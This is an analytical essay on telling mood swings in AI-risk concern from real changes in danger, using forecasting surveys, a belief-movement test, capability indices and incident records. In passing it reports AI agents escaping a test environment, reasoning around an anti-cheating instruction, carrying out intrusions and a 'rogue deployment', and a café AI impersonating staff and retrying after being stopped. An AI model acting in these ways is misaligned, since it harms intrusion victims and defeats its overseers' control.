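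A poll taken after the summer's incidents can't be compared with the AI Impacts surveys. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the poll, which the news site Cybernews conducted among 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. About 22% said that AGI, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already existed. Even if the 103 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 8 points. The poll doesn't show that researchers brought their dates forward from 2042 to the present, because the AI Impacts surveys asked about AI that is better and cheaper than everyone at every task, which is much harder to achieve.

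### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Researchers can therefore tell whether a shift in the results comes from individuals changing their minds or from different people answering.

In April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI's arrival at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This demanding definition is one reason the dates are so much later than the Metaculus date, though the panel may also be more sceptical.

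The panel's short-term forecasts can be checked sooner. One concerns METR's measure of the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. It stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. This implies a doubling time of about seven months:

8.4 months ÷ log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 7.1 months

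If the measure instead doubled every four months, in line with the recent trend, it would reach about 6.4 hours. So experts were predicting a return to roughly the pace of the years before mid-2024. They were even more cautious about later years. If their forecast for 2026 were right and the pace then held, the measure would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. A forecaster may have a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips, but experts who hadn't kept up with the trend would give similar answers.

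METR added a result for an early version of Mythos to its chart on 8 May, towards the end of the survey. People who answered after that date had seen evidence that earlier respondents hadn't. To measure how much a new result changes opinion, the institute would need to compare the same people's answers before and after it.

The project's first report also contained a mistake because the framing of one question misled even the people who wrote it. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the outcome. The institute first presented the answers as direct probabilities of the outcome, and corrected this after readers objected. A panellist who predicts that 20% of her colleagues will later say AI progress was rapid may think rapid progress has a 20% chance, or she may be sure that progress will be moderate and that a fifth of the panel will disagree about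 what counts as rapid.

### Individual changes of mind

Personal accounts can show how a change of mind happens but not how common it is, because people who have changed their minds have more reason to write about it than people who haven't. The accounts may also be tidier than what really happened.

On 5 September 2025, during the gloom about AI progress, Nathan Young wrote in *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (Young, 2025) that his probability of disaster had fallen from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. He calls these figures "vibewise" and says he wrote the post in about half an hour. Of the eleven considerations he lists, five reduce the risk, three increase it and three are uncertain. Two of the reassuring ones are that the public was coming to dislike AI and that revenue was spreading across many companies, which made it less likely that one of them would become too powerful to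 govern.

Lowering a risk estimate from 5% to 1% requires evidence about five times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. Young's list doesn't obviously amount to that. Some items are old arguments, such as people's long record of wrongly predicting the end of the world. Another is that other people's timelines seemed to be getting longer, which would leave more time for regulation. It is reasonable to think that more time would reduce the danger, but this made his estimate depend on the same mood that reversed three months later. If his worry had risen again in January only because other people's timelines had shortened, he would have been following other people's opinions both times.

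The opposite change appears in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who works for an AI safety organisation. The writer had previously put the risk at between 5% and 15%, a range chosen "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". After the attack on Hugging Face, the writer expected a serious loss of control unless society responded, but thought it probably would. The post gives no new probability.

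Part of the writer's change of mind was clearly a response to new evidence. The writer had once scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a laboratory test, and then OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The writer also learned that one of the agents had reasoned its way around an instruction not to cheat, and concluded that OpenAI was more reckless than expected. But the writer also credits the vividness of the incident with removing a "protective emotional buffer". Vividness isn't evidence, but it can correct an earlier error if the old estimate was low because a higher one would have been uncomfortable, as the writer now thinks it was.

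Other accounts concern specialists, whose estimates may rest on more knowledge. Wiblin reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the American government, wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The hacking incidents came to light between the two statements and could explain the difference. But the statements don't prove that he became more worried, because the March one was about timing and the September one was also about danger.

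Many prominent advocates of AI safety barely changed their views in 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or campaign on the subject, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Most had slightly lengthened their timelines, and some were relieved to have more time, but they still thought AGI would be extremely dangerous. Trump administration advisers drew a very different conclusion from the same year. David Sacks said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

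Slow progress is evidence against imminent AGI, but it reveals little about whether AGI would be safe. Russell told the interviewer that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", so his steady concern was consistent with his argument. People who have built careers on warning about AI may also be slow to notice evidence against their views, and steadiness alone can't show which explanation is right. It is fairer to check whether they treat good and bad news alike. If someone didn't become less worried when timelines lengthened in 2025, on the grounds that the danger doesn't depend on the date, they shouldn't have become more worried merely because timelines shortened again that winter.

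## How to tell a swing in concern from a change in the risk

The excess-movement test can help to judge whether concern about AI has swung. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derived it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* from the rule that people should never expect the next piece of news to raise or lower their estimate on average. Augenblick and colleagues used the test on betting and option prices.

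### Movement and uncertainty

Suppose someone gives a probability for an event, hears some news, and gives another. Call the two probabilities p₁ and p₂. The test compares two quantities:

movement = (p₂ − p₁)²

fall in uncertainty = p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)

The expression p(1 − p) works as a measure of uncertainty because it peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when the person is certain either way. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

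2p₁² − 2p₁p₂ − p₁ + p₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

Before the news arrives, the first bracket is a known number. The second averages zero for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, because her next probability equals her present one on average. The difference therefore also averages zero, and so does its sum over many steps. Over any period, a Bayesian's expected sum of squared changes equals her expected fall in p(1 − p).

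Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Someone who wants two heads starts with a probability of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.1875. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and her probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two movements is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

Now take someone whose estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 goes 10%, 20%, 10%, 20%, 10%:

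movement = 4 × 0.10² = 0.04

fall in uncertainty = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

All of the movement is excess. She has had two scares and two recoveries, and is no more certain than when she began.

### Why one person's record proves little

A Bayesian could produce that record by chance if she happened to receive bad news, then good, then bad, then good. Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 10% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64. Each ten-point change adds 0.01, so she would need 165 of them to exceed 1.64, which would take nearly 14 years at one a month. The limit is cautious because it allows for the worst possible pattern of news, but exceeding even a limit a quarter as high would take more than 40 changes.

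Researchers can get a stronger result by pooling many people and questions. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to trust the pooled test only when total movement is at least 3. Seventy-five people with the record above would reach that total. But if all 75 were reacting to the same two scares, they would provide little more evidence than one person.

Smaller swings are even harder to detect. The learner in the worked example, who wrongly thinks a fixed risk is drifting, changes her estimate by less than two percentage points in a typical month. Her movement adds up to about 0.0035 a year, so it would take about 860 such learners, answering monthly for a year, to reach a total of 3. A normal survey panel would probably miss these swings, even though they are real.

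A single scare also looks excessive even when it is fully justified. If someone moves from 10% to 20%, the formula gives

(2 × 0.10 − 1)(0.10 − 0.20) = 0.08

The result is positive because 20% is closer to 50% than her earlier estimate, so she has become less certain. For a Bayesian, falls in the estimate during quiet periods offset such jumps on average. The test is therefore fair only if the researcher chooses the period in advance. Choosing the summer of 2026 because people became alarmed that summer leaves out the quiet periods, so the test will show excess movement even among sensible people.

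The question must also describe one fixed event, such as "an AI catastrophe before 2100". "An AI catastrophe in the next five years" covers a different five years each time someone asks. Forecast dates are also unsuitable. Augenblick and Rabin show that, unless we know how uncertain a Bayesian was about the outcome, she could easily have produced any sequence of expected values, however wild. The shifts in Metaculus's date for general AI therefore can't show by themselves that forecasters overreacted, though changes in their probability of general AI by a set date could.

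Finally, the same people must answer each time, or differences between samples will look like changes of mind. Careless answers can look like changes of mind too. If someone's real belief never changes but her answers are typically off by three points, her apparent movement is 0.0018 a month, or about 0.02 a year. Errors of this size made little difference in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, but the simulated people started at 50% and ended up nearly certain. People learn very little about 2100 from a year of news, so most of the movement in a survey about AI risk could come from careless answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide suitable data if it repeated the same questions.

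The test detects unjustified movement in beliefs and does not measure the danger itself. Passing it doesn't prove good judgement. Someone who ignores all news about AI will pass because their estimate never changes, and someone who starts with an absurd estimate but updates it correctly will pass too. Failing it doesn't show that the danger stayed the same, since people can change their minds too often while a danger is growing.

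### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, or 32% more if the final step to certainty, when each outcome became known, is excluded. The 32% figure is the better comparison for AI risk because nobody will learn the outcome soon.

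Excess movement in forecasts was partly a personal habit. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71. Random reporting error could explain the overall excess only if answers near 50% were typically off by about 13 points. The organisers paid people for taking part rather than for accuracy, so professionals might do better.

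A baseball website's formula failed the test in the other direction, as its estimates of each team's chance of winning moved 7% too little. The formula looks up how past games ended from a similar position, and it may be relying on old games that no longer resemble current ones. Since a formula has no emotions, this shows that estimates can fail the test without panic or complacency.

Betfair prices moved 4.6% too much during games, but only 1.2% too much once Augenblick and Rabin excluded very small bets. Augenblick and colleagues later found that prices there moved too much early in games and too little late in them, which these averages don't show.

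If AI forecasts moved 32% more than what people had learned would justify, about three-quarters of that movement would still be justified. These results are therefore a reason to expect some swings, but not to dismiss a large change of mind as a change of mood.

### Four other signs

Most records of concern are too short or too vague for the formal test. The table lists four other signs and how each should look if concern merely swung, if new evidence revealed an existing danger, or if the danger itself rose.

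| Sign | Swing | New evidence of an old danger | Real rise in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern a year later, without reassuring news | Back near its old level | Still higher | Still higher, and rising if the danger is |
| An independent indicator | Flat, or moves only after concern does | Turns out to have been high for some time | Moves before concern does |
| People with different sources | Only those who share a source change their minds | They agree once they have seen the evidence | They grow worried separately, for different reasons |
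| Triggers named in advance | Not met; people give reasons they never mentioned before | Met by something that was already true | Met, although earlier checks found that it wasn't |

The most obvious sign of a swing is that concern later falls, but this takes time to appear and can mislead. Concern should fall if companies fix the fault that caused it, and it can stay high without good reason if campaigners and newspapers keep repeating the original story. A later fall is easier to judge if people write down, during the alarm, what news would justify it. If concern falls without any of that news, it was probably too high before or is too low now.

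An indicator is useful only if public concern can't change it. The number of newspaper articles about rogue AI fails this condition completely. The number of recorded incidents fails it partly, because worried companies search harder for incidents.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their views independently. A government agency that checks its own computer logs, a programmer who uses agents every day and a researcher with access to unreleased models all see different evidence. If all three become worried without having read each other's reports, they are less likely to be making the same mistake. In practice they usually have read them, so it helps to ask what each saw first-hand.

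Naming triggers in advance prevents people from inventing reasons after their mood has changed. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment named one that anyone can check later: a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But a trigger can still be badly chosen, because an AI might meet it in an artificial test and be harmless in practice, or become dangerous in a way that nobody had listed.

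### Measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of about 40 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI instead splits the data at April 2024 and finds a rise of about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards, but it warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, it finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability.

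"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points. *General capability*, a sceptical essay, compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The distance between two scores depends on the statistical model behind the scale. People also design new tests around what current models can and can't do, so the index doesn't measure models against a fixed standard. The index is better for checking whether a trend suddenly changed than for measuring how much more capable one model is than another.

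METR's time horizon is easier to picture because it's measured in hours of human work. The main chart uses tasks that an AI completes half the time, rather than the 80% in the forecasting panel's question. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that an AI always succeeds at a third of these tasks, sometimes at another third and never at the rest. The human times come from professionals who had never seen the software. Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long, which would make the AI look less impressive.

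METR has also run out of tasks that are hard enough. Globaia, an educational group, notes that the chart had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. If the line flattens after that, the cause may be a lack of harder tasks rather than a slowdown in AI.

The UK AI Security Institute tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, so its results bear more directly on danger than a general score does. The institute is a government body and doesn't sell AI, though it depends on developers for access to their unreleased models. Even a perfect test would show only what a model can do under test conditions. How much harm follows depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

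### Thresholds and incident records

Several developers have announced in advance the levels of model ability at which they will take stricter precautions, but each developer chooses its own thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides whether a model has reached them.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger from AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing could influence the answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right, but outsiders learn less from a company's announcement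 that a model is below a threshold than from an independent test.

Many of these indicators come from METR. Its *Featured Research* lists its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, its report on the danger from agents inside AI companies and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR says it takes no payment for this work, though the companies provide access to their models. Its judgements are valuable, but three worrying reports from METR are not three independent sources. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

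Incident records have the advantage of measuring actual events, but they count only the events that someone finds and reports. If agents cause 100 incidents a month and companies detect 20 of them, the record shows 20. If the companies then install better monitoring and detect 60, the record triples while agents behave as before. Reports that take months to appear cause the opposite error, because they make the most recent period look quieter than it was.

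A record of incidents would be more useful if the people keeping it grouped incidents by the date they happened, searched the same kinds of logs in the same way each month, and reported how many hours agents had worked. If the number of incidents per hour of work stayed constant while companies ran ten times as many agents, each agent would be no more dangerous than before, but people would face ten times as many incidents.

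Records of software flaws have the same problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its model Mythos. Most of those flaws existed before anyone found them. The spike suggests that AI had become much better at finding weaknesses, which could help attackers. But Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to fix flaws before its public release, and each fix made their software safer.

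For this reason, no measure of capability is a measure of risk. A capable AI that never tries to do harm, or that people catch and stop when it does, can do less damage than a less capable one that a company gives passwords to and leaves unsupervised. The best indicator would combine what an AI can do with what it tends to do and how well people supervise it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one attempt, the Frontier Risk Report, which examined the abilities of AI companies' internal models, whether the models pursued their developers' intended goals, and how closely the companies monitored them.

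### The gloom after GPT-5

We can use the index to check the claim that AI progress was on trend when people became gloomy in autumn 2025. The next table lists every model that set a new best score between December 2024 and December 2025. The last column shows what the best score would have been if it had risen from o1's level by exactly 14 points a year.

| Release date | Model | Score | Expected from o1 |
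|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 142.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 146.7 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 147.3 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 149.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 151.6 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 153.9 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 155.6 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 156.4 |

GPT-5 scored 1.6 points below this line, but the gap depends on the starting point. Measured from o1-mini, released in September 2024, the same trend predicts 149.3, and GPT-5 scored higher than that. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for o1 is 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 in this edition of the index but 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It is therefore fair to describe GPT-5 as either on trend or slightly below it.

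The best score rose by 11.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and by 14.7 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. By this measure, AI improved faster during the months of gloom than in the months before.

But people in early November 2025 didn't yet have the December score. The best score had risen by only 0.3 points over the previous three months, when the trend implied about 3.5, so some disappointment was reasonable. Yet there had been a similar pause early in the year, when no released model beat o1 for more than three months, and the mood then was euphoric. The enthusiasts did have one good reason, because OpenAI had announced o3's results in December 2024, long before releasing it. Pauses of this length are normal, because the best score rises only when a better model comes out. GPT-4, for example, stayed at the top for about a year.

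The other signs are mixed. The mood reversed within months, as a swing should, but it did so after programmers had tried Claude Opus 4.5, which gave them real evidence. Many of the pessimists drew on the same series of sceptical podcast interviews. Wiblin also describes a separate belief among journalists and academics that GPT-5 had shown that progress was more or less over, and thinks this belief had little to do with the technical arguments. Anyone who held it in August could have tested it by predicting, for example, that the best score would rise by less than two points by the end of the year, when in fact it rose by five.

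The score of Claude Opus 4.5, the model that ended the pessimism, complicates this verdict. It was 149.97, almost exactly the same as GPT-5's. If programmers were right that Opus 4.5 could suddenly finish long projects alone, the index did not reflect the most important improvement of the year. It could also have failed to reflect a real weakness in the autumn, when agents were too unreliable for most work.

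So the belief that progress had stopped was mostly a swing in opinion, while the belief that AI wasn't yet very useful was largely correct until late November, and neither belief was about danger.

### The alarm of July to September 2026

The intrusions by AI agents that came to light between July and September 2026 were new evidence for almost everyone. The dates help to show whether the danger had also risen, which is a separate question.

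Several warning signs came before the first disclosure, on 21 July. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, was based on work in February and March with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. The spike in software flaws followed in June. Some of the intrusions had also happened by then, including Gemini's in May and the one in Australia in June.

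The AI managing the Stockholm café gave a small public example of this behaviour when it impersonated an employee of the company running the experiment to try to get an alcohol licence. Wiblin, who recorded his account before the Hugging Face attack, says the AI was caught and told to stop, then tried again in another employee's name. The same disregard for instructions is more serious in an agent that can break into computers than in one that runs a café.

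The general index shows no jump in July. The best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, which is close to the existing trend. No model released in July beat that score, though companies may have been testing better ones internally.

Most likely, the danger from agents rose gradually over the winter and spring, as they became more capable and companies let them work with less supervision, and the July disclosures revealed much of this rise at once. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* argues that OpenAI disclosed incidents only when outsiders forced it to, and that the public might never have heard of the attack if Hugging Face hadn't spoken up. If that is right, the number of disclosures depends partly on how hard outsiders push, and a month with few disclosures is poor evidence of safety.

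How much someone should have changed their mind in July depends on what they already knew. Suppose METR's report and the July attack were both evidence of the same fact, that agents can get out of control and sometimes try to, and that this fact is twice as likely in a world headed for disaster as in one that isn't. A man who had heard nothing before July should raise his estimate of the chance of disaster from 10% to 18% when he hears of the attack. A woman who read the report in May and found it fairly convincing might already have gone from 10% to nearly 16%, so the attack should raise her estimate by less than three points, also to 18%. Both have updated correctly, although he will seem to have overreacted and she will seem complacent.

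People with different sources of evidence did become worried. METR had seen internal models, the Australian government was a victim, and India's cybersecurity agency found intrusions into Indian organisations. Their sources overlapped less than those behind most press coverage, although the Indian organisations learned of the intrusions from AI companies. METR's finding didn't fully meet the trigger that sceptics had named in 2023, because a minimal rogue deployment doesn't have to be able to survive attempts to shut it down.

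The disclosures may have changed the risk afterwards. Companies paused training and delayed a release, which probably lowered the risk for a while. But a commenter on the same post argues that a serious warning can make advanced AI seem more important, which increases the pressure on each country to build it first. The risk from a race could then rise even as the risk from careless testing falls.

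It is too early to judge the alarm of 2026 by whether it later reverses. By the end of November 2026, only about four months had passed since the first disclosure, and new ones had kept appearing until late October. Suppose that by autumn 2027 concern has fallen back to its early 2026 level. If independent testers have found that companies can now contain their agents, people will have had good reason to relax. If nobody has checked, or if checks have found the same weaknesses, the fall will be the swing, and the alarm of 2026 will have been closer to the truth.
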